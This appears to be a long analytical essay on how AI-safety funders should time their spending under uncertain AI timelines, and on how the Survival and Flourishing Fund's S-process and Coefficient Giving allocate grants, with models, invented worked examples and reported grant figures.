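A funder certain that transformative AI is decades away can invest most of its money, train people, and leave urgent work until it knows more, while one certain that AI will arrive in three years should spend nearly everything now. A funder that considers all the possible arrival dates and how likely each is does some of both and changes its plan as the years pass.

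An invented example shows how much these schedules differ. A funder has 100 units of money, and AI will arrive at the end of either the first decade or the second. Money saved from the first decade doubles by the second, a return of about 7% a year. The good done in each decade grows with the square root of the money spent in it, and money left over when AI arrives does no good.

| Funder's belief | Spent in first decade | Left for second decade | Good if AI comes early | Good if AI comes late | Expected good at even odds |
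|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of early arrival | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Certain of late arrival | 33 | 133 | 5.8 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Even odds | 67 | 67 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 12.2 |

If AI comes early, the funder with even odds does 18% less good than it could have, and if AI comes late, it does 6% less. If news during the first few months raised its estimate of the chance of early arrival to 80%, it would plan to spend 93 units in the first decade. If the estimate fell to 20%, it would plan to spend 44.

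### Equal expected good in every year

The general rule is that the last dollar should do the same expected good in every year. Let $q_t$ be the probability that AI has not arrived by year $t$, $r$ the yearly return on investments, and $m_t$ the good done by the last dollar spent in year $t$ if there is still time for it to help. A funder can't improve its schedule by moving money between years if

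$$(1+r)^t\,q_t\,m_t$$

is the same for every year in which it spends. If the figure is higher for 2027 than for 2030, some of the 2030 money should go out in 2027 instead, until diminishing returns close the gap.

With a 7% return and a 10% chance that AI arrives within the year, a dollar kept for a year is worth 1.07 × 0.90 = 0.96 of a dollar spent today. Waiting makes sense only if next year's grants will be about 4% better than this year's. If the chance is 3%, the kept dollar is worth 1.04, so waiting is better unless this year's grants are about 4% better than next year's. The return and the risk cancel out at a yearly chance of about 6.5%.

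Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years averages about 4.4% a year, which favors waiting by only 2% a year. Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term is about 11% a year, which favors spending by only 5% a year. The quality of the available grants, $m_t$, could easily change by more than either amount from one year to the next, so most of the argument about timing is about $m_t$.

### Building first or working first

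Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should mostly build capacity first and do direct research later. His main reason was "nearsightedness", meaning that it is easier to see what would help when the danger is closer. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later find that they chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

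Other kinds of work lose value if delayed. Changing a movement's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and so does acquiring lasting skills or political influence. Growth compounds, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages, each building on the one before, which is a reason to start early. He was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

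Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or win academic respect for the field, though he valued this work mainly for building capacity. His advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He inferred that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away and did not separately consider the chance that it was much closer, so his advice came close to assuming a late date.

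*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with work for AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so extra work has diminishing returns. Many people will have had time to work on the problem if AI comes late, but only those already working on it can help if AI comes soon.

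His first model compares the value $v$ of a little extra work on each problem:

$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{late}}}=\frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{late}}}\times\frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{late}}}\times\frac{w_{\text{late}}}{w_{\text{soon}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of facing the problem, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be, and $w$ is the total work the problem would receive before the deadline. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

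The second model assumes that work on a problem leads to more work on it. If someone enlarges a field by 1% today and the field grows exponentially, it will still be 1% larger when AI arrives, whenever that is. The value of the work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem, not on the arrival date. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives an early-to-late ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on late scenarios is now worth about 50% more than work on early ones.

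The two models make the disagreement clear. Early scenarios deserve extra weight if today's work mainly adds to a fixed stock, while late scenarios deserve it if that work mainly attracts other people. The numbers are very uncertain, and the first model's result ranges from 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates to 153 with their highest. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and weakly favoured more work on early scenarios. He also suspected that people avoid such work because AI probably won't come soon, and two decades of effort would then look wasted.

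### Compounding, crowding and learning

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of Taylor and MacAskill's note, gives more recent reasons to save. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2026 to 2035, its resources would grow to between 2.4 and 7.5 times their initial size. Money may also be easier to spend later, because a funder with access to controlled, human-level AI could pay for as many equally skilled copies as it liked without recruiting anyone.

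On the other hand, governments and other donors will have had longer to notice the problem, so the best opportunities may be gone. Taylor and MacAskill also estimate that the future after an avoided takeover is worth more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2045 (93% more for Taylor, 58% for MacAskill), mainly because authoritarian governments may have more influence by the later date. They still tentatively favour 2045 scenarios for work that tries to improve the future other than by preventing a takeover, such as work to prevent coups. That work only helps if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely on long timelines.

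Waiting also lets a funder learn, but some of the learning comes from spending. In the discussion of *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, one donor regretted putting money into a donor-advised fund, an account that generally pays out only to registered charities, because the best opportunities now seemed to be elsewhere. That seems to favor keeping one's options open, but another participant replied that the donor had only postponed the choice, and that trying to give the money away well at the time might have revealed those opportunities sooner. A further comment was that people will be wiser in a year mostly because of what they do in the meantime, which money helps fund.

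### Cook and Corlouer's model

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to combine most of these effects in one calculation. They imagined a single funder controlling all the effective altruism money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and how much on influence over AI development, and invests the rest.

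The model tracks three quantities, which are money $M$, research $R$ and influence $I$. A dot means the rate of change, and $x_R$ and $x_I$ are the yearly spending on research and influence:

$$\dot M = r(t)\,M - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R}R^{\alpha_R} - \delta_R R$$

$$\dot I = c(t)\,x_I^{\eta_I}I^{\alpha_I} - \delta_I I$$

The exponents $\eta$ set how fast returns diminish. On Cook's guesses, doubling spending on research speeds up its growth by only 23%, and doubling spending on influence speeds up its growth by 15%. A positive $\alpha$ means that having more of something makes it cheaper to get more. The $\delta$ terms represent decay. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, but influence has a half-life of under three years, because the companies a funder influences may fall behind. Competition for influence pushes $c(t)$ down until a unit costs 50 times what it did in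 2015.

Research and influence combine into a preparedness score,

$$S=\big(\gamma R^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)I^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\gamma$ is the relative importance of research and $\rho$ sets how well one can replace the other. The probability of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}}$$

An extra unit of preparedness does little at the bottom of the curve, a lot in the middle, and little again at the top. The constants $l$ and $S_0$ express how hard the user thinks the problem is.

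For the AI timeline, the user gives two points, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the model fits a smooth distribution $p(t)$ to them. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt,$$

where the discount rate $d$, set at 2% a year, covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. This is expected-value weighting applied to arrival dates.

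### The recommended rates

The table gives the average share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels differ in how likely success would have been if AGI had arrived immediately, and in how steep the curve is.

| Difficulty (chance of success in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
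| Medium (10%) | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard (4%) | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the two ranges in different places. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best schedule raised the objective $U$ by 39% when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median arrival date was 2030, but by less than 2% when the problem was hard and the median was 2050.

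A later median arrival date always means slower spending. A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median is 2030 but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050, probably because the curve is S-shaped. From the 2022 starting point, one more unit of preparedness adds 3.75 percentage points to the chance of success in the easy case and only about 0.2 in the hard case. If the median is decades away, a funder facing a hard problem has time to let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but it doesn't if the median is 2030.

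The curve also makes the best schedule depend on how much money the funder starts with. Starting with ten times as much roughly doubled the objective, in line with Karnofsky's guess about diminishing returns, but starting with a tenth as much cut it by 71%. Richer funders should spend a larger share each year because they can reach the steep part of the curve quickly, while poorer funders should save until they can reach it.

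The model rarely recommends that a funder that expects AI soon save its money for scenarios where AI arrives late. It did so in one case where the chance of success was initially 0.1%, other catastrophes were unlikely and research could largely replace influence. It can also recommend rapid early spending when the median arrival date is 2050, if influence is essential and will soon become expensive. In both cases, a funder that planned only for its median date would spend on the wrong schedule.

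### How far to trust the model

The model's inputs date from 2022. It starts with $4 billion for AI risk, which grows at 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion for effective altruism as a whole, but more than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed within weeks of publication. Excluding his fortune, the community's capital had grown by about 6% a year since 2015. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, slower growth lowered the best spending rate.

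The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 he let nearly all of them vary at random and looked for spending schedules that did well on average. The best constant rate was only 4 to 6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few samples, but they are a better guide for an uncertain funder than any single cell of the table. They also support faster spending much less strongly.

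It is unclear from the model whether a funder that expects a warning before AGI should save more. Some versions include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Being able to spend 10% of the money over the last six months raised the objective by 36% and also raised the recommended spending rate before then. But Cook suggested that the recommended rate in his later simulations, which include such an alarm, would probably be higher without one.

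Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest omission from their model was research that other people would do anyway. This omission matters most if timelines are long, and the same factor favoured early scenarios in Cotton-Barratt's first model. They also assumed that spending can't delay AI, although delaying it is one purpose of policy work.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes a second model, in which the funder builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them up in a burst of direct work. The burst peaks after the single most likely arrival date. A commenter on the forum copy objected, asking whether this was absurd enough to discredit the model. This is less strange than it sounds because AI timelines usually have a long right tail, so most of the probability lies after the most likely date, as in Kokotajlo's forecast. But the result also depends on the strong assumption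 that the funder's capacity keeps growing at 20% a year or more.

A simpler model leads to more cautious advice. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends investing everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spending about 3% a year once the median date is within a few decades, and spending more slowly after that date passes. According to *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the rate in that model never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. Part of the difference is probably that this model counts money left over after AGI as valuable and Cook and Corlouer's does not. Before choosing a spending rate, a funder therefore needs to decide whether it would have any use for money if AI goes well.

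### Limited staff and few good applicants

Spending 12% of $4 billion would come to $480 million a year, and 35% would come to $1.4 billion. Open Philanthropy had spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Even the moderate schedule would have required the field to find several times as many good grants almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders lacked vetting capacity and projects that could absorb a lot of money, but their model uses the same returns curve for every year.

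The shortage has persisted. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff write that as their AI timelines shortened, they put more effort into gaps for which no good applications had arrived. Working out a strategy and then finding people to carry it out takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so they closed a call for proposals to make time for it. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

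Over a decade, a funder should hire enough staff to make any grants that would do more good now than later. It can't fix a staff shortage within a few months, because new grantmakers take time to find and train. While the shortage lasts, the funder saves money it would rather spend now, because the last dollar spent this year does more expected good than the last dollar spent in a later year. An outsider could easily mistake this saving for a belief in long timelines.

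The limit is a reason to build capacity before it seems necessary, even for a funder that thinks advanced AI is unlikely to arrive early. It also gives smaller donors who know the field well a reason to give now, since they can make grants that a large funder doesn't have time to find.

### Projects for early and late arrival

*AGI timelines in governance* (Campos, 2022) lists which strategies look better if AGI arrives before 2030 and which look better if it arrives later. The table shows this list beside two from 2026.

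| Source | Better if AI comes soon | Better if AI comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Campos | Promoting a security mindset in companies already building AI; corporate governance | General community building; an AI safety community in China |
| Forethought | Plans using existing safety techniques; investing in the leading AI companies | Outreach to students; backing junior politicians; an AI safety field in China |
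| Ord | Direct work on safety and governance while few others do it | New research fields and organisations; foundational research; doctorates; books; treaties |

Campos's reasoning is mainly about who will be in charge. He was 85% confident that AGI before 2030 would come from an organisation already trying to build it, and 70% confident that national policy would not have strong effects by then. After 2030 he expected more companies and some governments to be competing, with China more likely to lead. His percentages for the strategies are harder to use. He was 90% confident that community building is more promising on the later timeline, but a funder also needs to know whether it is slightly better or ten times better.

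The lists agree that work inside today's companies suits early AI and that work related to China suits late AI. In his 2026 essay on broad timelines, which Forethought also published, Ord writes that by 2035 a financial crash may have eliminated the current leading companies, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. He advises funders who take late arrival seriously to be less attached to plans that depend on the details of today's world and more open to plans that would fail now. He also advises against making claims that will look discredited if AI comes late.

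Taylor and MacAskill point out that direct work on early scenarios also helps if AI takes longer, because it builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems. Work on later scenarios is less often useful if AI arrives early. For example, a student who starts a doctorate now will contribute little to an emergency in 2028.

### Planning on short timelines alone

This asymmetry supports acting first on early scenarios. A funder that wrongly prepares for early AI still has time to change course, whereas one that wrongly prepares for late AI does not. *We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar case for giving soon, arguing that new donors may not be ready before the critical period and that existing donors lose less by giving too early than too late. But its other arguments, that organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust and that the first groups to arrive set the agenda,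 fit a longer horizon. They support starting early on slow projects, which would not have time to produce results if AI came in two years.

Ord rejects the advice to fund only what pays off within a year or two. Wiblin (2026) summarises his view in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, saying that losing even half of a five-year project's expected value because AI could arrive first hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a short-term one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His example of slow growth is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. He and Will MacAskill started it in 2009, and over 10,000 people have since joined.

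On Ord's forecast, a five-year project needs to be 25% better than an immediate one to make up for the risk of being too late. On Kokotajlo's, which has a median of 2030, it needs to be a little over twice as good. If immediate work is also three times as valuable because so few people are doing it, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the five-year project needs to be nearly four times as good on Ord's forecast and over six times as good on Kokotajlo's. Many slow projects would not be that much better, but a new research field or a treaty might be, even on Kokotajlo's forecast.

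Ord thinks that governments do too little to prepare for early AI. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, though he admits that it is hard to see the whole portfolio. He suggests that different people specialise in different periods. That works for researchers and small donors, but a funder that supplies much of the field's money has less freedom to specialise. If it ignores late scenarios, there may be nobody else to fund work on them.

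## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for combining several evaluators

A funder can give several evaluators who disagree a say over its money and let each back what they believe in, rather than specialising in early or late scenarios itself. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, gives this way through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) puts the total at about $150 million for more than 300 projects. Oliver Habryka, whose team helped build the software SFF uses, writes in *lightcone commons* (2026) that most of Tallinn's money goes to work on superintelligent AI, but that the evaluators have also backed longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights.

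### From curves to grants

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". As Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, each evaluator, or "recommender", draws a curve for each application showing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. A program then cycles through the recommenders, each time allotting some money to the application for which that recommender's curves show the next dollar doing the most good.

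The recommenders look at the result, discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves until the last meeting. They vote only on which topics to discuss first, so an application doesn't have to win a vote to get money.

Tallinn and any other donors in the round each draw the same kind of curve for every recommender. It shows how much the donor values letting that recommender direct another dollar, so a donor can rely heavily on one recommender at first and turn to others as the first one's best ideas run out. Donors can also adjust the final amounts or make grants that didn't come out of the process.

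### Two recommenders and three applicants

Suppose a donor has $100,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally. They take turns directing $10,000 at a time, with Ann going first. The table shows the value each recommender assigns to the first dollar given to each applicant. The value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero once the applicant has received $200,000. All the numbers are invented.

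| Applicant | Ann | Ben | Average | Grant if they take turns | Grant on averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual theory project | 10 | 0 | 5 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Training course | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Policy group | 7 | 7 | 7 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Ann puts all five of her turns into the theory project because, even after $50,000, she values its next dollar at 7.5, which is more than she values the first dollar to anything else. Ben starts with the course, switches to the policy group once the course has $30,000, and then gives the course another $10,000.

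If the donor averaged the two sets of curves and spent the money accordingly, the theory project would get nothing, because the course and the policy group would both still be worth more than 5 per dollar when the money ran out. The theory project would also fail a majority vote, since only one of the two recommenders wants it.

Whether the donor should prefer taking turns depends on how the donor interprets the disagreement between Ann and Ben. Taking turns does about 24% more good than averaging by Ann's scores, and about 46% less by Ben's. If Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right, taking turns does 12% less expected good. A donor who considers their scores equally reliable estimates of the same quantity should therefore average them.

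But a score of zero may only mean that Ben didn't understand the project or had no time to look at it. If Ann deserves more than about 73% of the weight, the theory project should get the first dollar even if the funder averages their scores. Or Ann and Ben may disagree about values. If so, taking turns, like splitting the budget, avoids having to put their scores on one scale. By contrast, approval voting in a moral parliament favours plans that many delegates can accept.

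### Averaging grants instead of scores

Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support also helped set the size of some grants to effective altruism organisations, including later ones to MIRI. Open Philanthropy attributed the size of its 2019 grant to MIRI to the committee's aggregated judgements. That description fits several ways of combining judgements, which differ greatly in how much influence they give a single enthusiastic member.

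The donor could instead average the members' proposed grants. With the whole $100,000 to allocate, Ann would give the theory project about $70,000 and Ben would give it nothing, so it would get $35,000, whereas it got nothing when the donor averaged the curves. Averaging everyone's ideal budget gives the same result as giving each person an equal share of the money to spend in the proportions of their ideal budget. The S-process differs mainly in that recommenders respond to what others have already funded, so Ann can leave the course for Ben to fund.

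Using the median would be much less favorable to the theory project. If a third member agreed with Ben, the median proposal would be zero, while the mean would still be about $23,000. The choice between mean and median would also matter a great deal for MIRI, whose research had divided Open Philanthropy's advisers. The size of the 2019 grant alone doesn't show whether the committee was broadly enthusiastic or one or two members raised the amount.

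### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 SFF added two groups of three recommenders, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, to its main group of six. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looks for ways AI could empower people who have little power. Recommenders in every track can fund any eligible application.

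SFF also added a simulated recommender to the S-process, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender". It has a small budget, and its curves are an equally weighted average of the other recommenders' curves.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recommenders | 12 | 12 |
| Total SFF had expected, $ million | 5–15 | 10–20 |
| Total recommended, $ million | 19.01 | 34.33 |
| Main Track | 11.78 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 3.29 | 13.99 |
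| Fairness Track | 2.26 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic mean | 1.69 | 3.58 |

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the largest sums went to the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, which together received $2.8 million, and to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, which received $1.1 million. University labs at Brown, Berkeley and Rhode Island received $854,000, all from the Fairness Track. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a separate 2024 round of $4.1 million for safety guarantees built into computing hardware.

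In 2025 the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, got the most money, $2 million. The AI Policy Institute and MIRI each got about $1.6 million, and SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, got $1.5 million. About $9.7 million of the year's total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such a pledge.

The track budgets turned out to be loose. SFF had expected the Freedom Track's recommenders to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but they directed $14 million. Applications flagged for freedom received only $11.8 million from all recommenders, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom Track's money went to projects that hadn't claimed to be about freedom. A track can exceed its planned budget because donors can move money towards recommenders they trust, through their curves for the recommenders and any final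 adjustments.

### Evidence that single champions matter

SFF writes that the S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. The 2025 results fit this. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations, 30 of which got money from only one of the three tracks and none from the synthetic mean. These 30 grants were fairly small, averaging about $150,000, against $514,000 for the other 58. Together they add up to $4.5 million, or 13% of the total.

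MIRI is the most striking case among the large grants. The Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000 for it and the Main Track $46,000, while the Fairness Track recommended nothing and the synthetic mean also came to zero. The table doesn't show that MIRI would have got nothing under averaging, because once the Freedom Track has given an organisation $1.5 million, the next dollar may look poor on the averaged curve even if the first looked excellent. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also run MIRI, which might explain that track's small contribution. Each track has three or six people, so the figures can't show whether MIRI had one strong supporter or three.

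SFF's method can fund grants that some recommenders oppose. SFF puts an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who wants to disown it publicly. In 2025 the biotech company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks and still got $667,000, mostly from the Main Track. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute had two and got $119,000, all from the Freedom Track. Both grants could easily have failed under a rule that required broad agreement.

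Other applicants have the opposite problem, because several evaluators quite like them but none ranks them first. In 2024, The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab together received $194,000, all from the synthetic mean. In 2025, the synthetic mean supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, an alignment research organisation. These grants suggest that reserving about a tenth of the money for averaging significantly helps projects that no evaluator ranks first.

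### Nine minutes an application

In *introducing lightcone commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who has been a recommender four times, says the 2026 round had more money, better software and a much better set of applicants than before. But the recommenders faced over 200 applications, even after a first filter, and SFF expected each of them to spend about 30 hours on the round. Divided equally, that is about nine minutes per application, including all the meetings. Mowshowitz has regularly spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. Although he already knew the process and many of the applicants, he still felt badly short of time and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

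In the discussion under *lightcone commons*, someone evidently involved in running SFF explained that recommenders must skim all 200 applications but need to evaluate only some, by drawing a curve and writing a note. Mowshowitz found even this wasteful, because the procedures required him to return to every application several times and work in small pieces.

With so little time, recommenders have to rely on shortcuts, such as whether they already know the applicant or whether a colleague is enthusiastic. That undermines one argument for using several evaluators, because twelve people who follow the same reputation are not judging independently. It also weakens the case for averaging, since many of the low scores will come from people who barely looked at the application.

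He also had trouble with the curves, because a recommender has to reduce many conflicting considerations to one number for the value of a marginal dollar. To choose that number, someone unsure about AI timelines has to decide how much to value a project whose benefits would come in ten years. The S-process has no rule for this. One recommender may weigh every timeline by expected value and another may assume that AI will come in 2028, but the program treats their curves the same way.

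Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, is meant to relieve the pressure by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their field, but a project unfamiliar to all of them may go unread. The platform opens a version of the S-process to other donors, and its tentative first group of donors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Donors who want to fund the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. The first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million, with results due by 22 October 2026. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which pays them for their time but gives them a reason to court donors.

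### Strategic recommenders and applicants

A recommender can gain by understating how much they value a project that others will fund. In a variant of the example, Ann values the course's first dollar at 9, the theory project's at 7 and the policy group's at 0, while Ben's scores are unchanged. If both are honest, the theory project gets $10,000, the course $60,000 and the policy group $30,000. If Ann pretends the course is worthless, she spends all her money on the theory project, and Ben still gives the course $40,000. The outcome is then about 20% better by Ann's real values and about 41% worse by Ben's.

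Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. This is plausible when recommenders read one another's notes and argue about them for weeks, but less so when they are too busy to read closely.

Averaging evaluators' scores rewards proposals that are acceptable to everyone, which tends to make them bland. Under the S-process, an applicant needs only one recommender who loves the project, so it has a reason to guess who that might be and write for them. The guess isn't always hard, because applicants can flag their proposals for a track and some recommenders identify themselves. Before the 2026 deadline, the podcaster Liron Shapira told his audience in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) that he was a Main Track recommender and urged them to apply. Such openness brings in projects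 SFF would otherwise miss, but it also lets applicants know whose views to echo.

Adding recommenders also raises the chance that at least one of them is badly wrong. If each of twelve people has an independent 5% chance of greatly overrating a harmless-looking but damaging project, the chance that at least one will champion it is 46%. An asterisk is a warning and doesn't block the grant. Tallinn can refuse to pay, so he is the safeguard against harmful grants, but he set up the process partly to avoid judging every project himself.

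### Whose worldviews count

The S-process can combine only the views of the recommenders who take part. Tallinn's written priorities guide all of them, and Shapira says the first is reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. A recommender who thought that risk negligible could in principle take part, but would be an odd choice for this donor. The fund's grants therefore reflect disagreement among people Tallinn respects, who disagree widely on some questions but not on others.

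SFF changes its recommenders each round, which can also affect an applicant's funding from year to year. MIRI got $54,000 in 2024 and about 30 times as much in 2025. New recommenders can't fully explain the increase, since the Freedom Track supplied nearly all the money in both years and Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on it both times. MIRI's plans may have changed, and 87% of the 2025 sum was a matching pledge. Still, an applicant that depends on one recommender's strong support could easily lose funding if that person isn't there the next round.

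The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) plans for 2026 suggest that it recognises how much the choice of recommenders matters. SFF expected to give $20–40 million that year. Besides the three tracks, it planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2–4 million and its own expert recommenders, to reach work that earlier rounds may not have supported. In effect, SFF planned to split its budget by cause before applying the S-process, because asking AI specialists to review a few animal welfare applications alongside the others would probably not have been enough.

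None of the tracks or themes represents a particular AI timeline. If every recommender expected AI within five years, none would be naturally inclined to support a ten-year project, and the synthetic mean would simply reflect their shared assumption.

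## Coefficient Giving's allocation in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient Giving says its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, has no track for a particular AI timeline. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to roughly triple its AI giving, and it increased its funding for GiveWell's health charities even faster.

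### What Coefficient Giving spends

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and over 50% more than the year before, according to chief executive Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a full public breakdown, though totals are available for some areas. In a forum discussion started by Eric Dalva, one participant said that Open Philanthropy used to publish an overview of its grants, but that Coefficient Giving features only selected grants on its fund pages.

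| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about 100 | about 100 | 1,000 |

The first two GiveWell figures are yearly averages of a $300 million commitment over three years.

AI and biosecurity made up roughly 40% of the 2025 total. For 2026, the three rows add up to at least $2.15 billion, excluding farm animals, housing policy and scientific research. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That looks too low, because Berger said in the same interview that it had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025.

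In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations instead of expanding existing ones. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### The AI grants

The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026 and the announcement of the grant to early July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well the nonprofit hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical research on alignment and combine this with rigorous experiments. It argues that the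 best systems can now make real progress on theory and that superintelligence might arrive in the next few years.

This is a change from the MIRI grant of 2016, when Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's theoretical agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the same funder is making its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, a group that does alignment theory, partly because transformative AI may be close. The two judgements are compatible, since Resolution expects AI to do much of the theoretical work, which no system could have done in 2016. Whether a short timeline counts for or against funding theory therefore depends on the tools available to theorists.

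Grantmaking has also become faster. MIRI got its $500,000 only after an unusually thorough review, while Resolution got 320 times as much six weeks after its first conversation with the funder. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This speed makes sense if a few months' delay would do more harm than the mistakes a slower review would catch. Making part of Resolution's money conditional also limits the loss if it can't hire.

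In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. It especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. On the project's page, it notes that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI until recently had nothing comparable. Coefficient Giving has also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity.

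A founder who starts a new institution in late 2026 has to hire a team and earn some trust before its work is much use. That delay is tolerable if transformative AI is five years away, but with only 18 months left the institution would be nearly useless. Tailwind is therefore a sign that the funder takes short timelines seriously but is not planning only for the shortest ones.

### The health grants

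In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year, close to the share that the 2018 plan gave to "straightforward charity". Seven months later it raised the sum to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving had therefore promised about as much as GiveWell expected to grant in the whole year.

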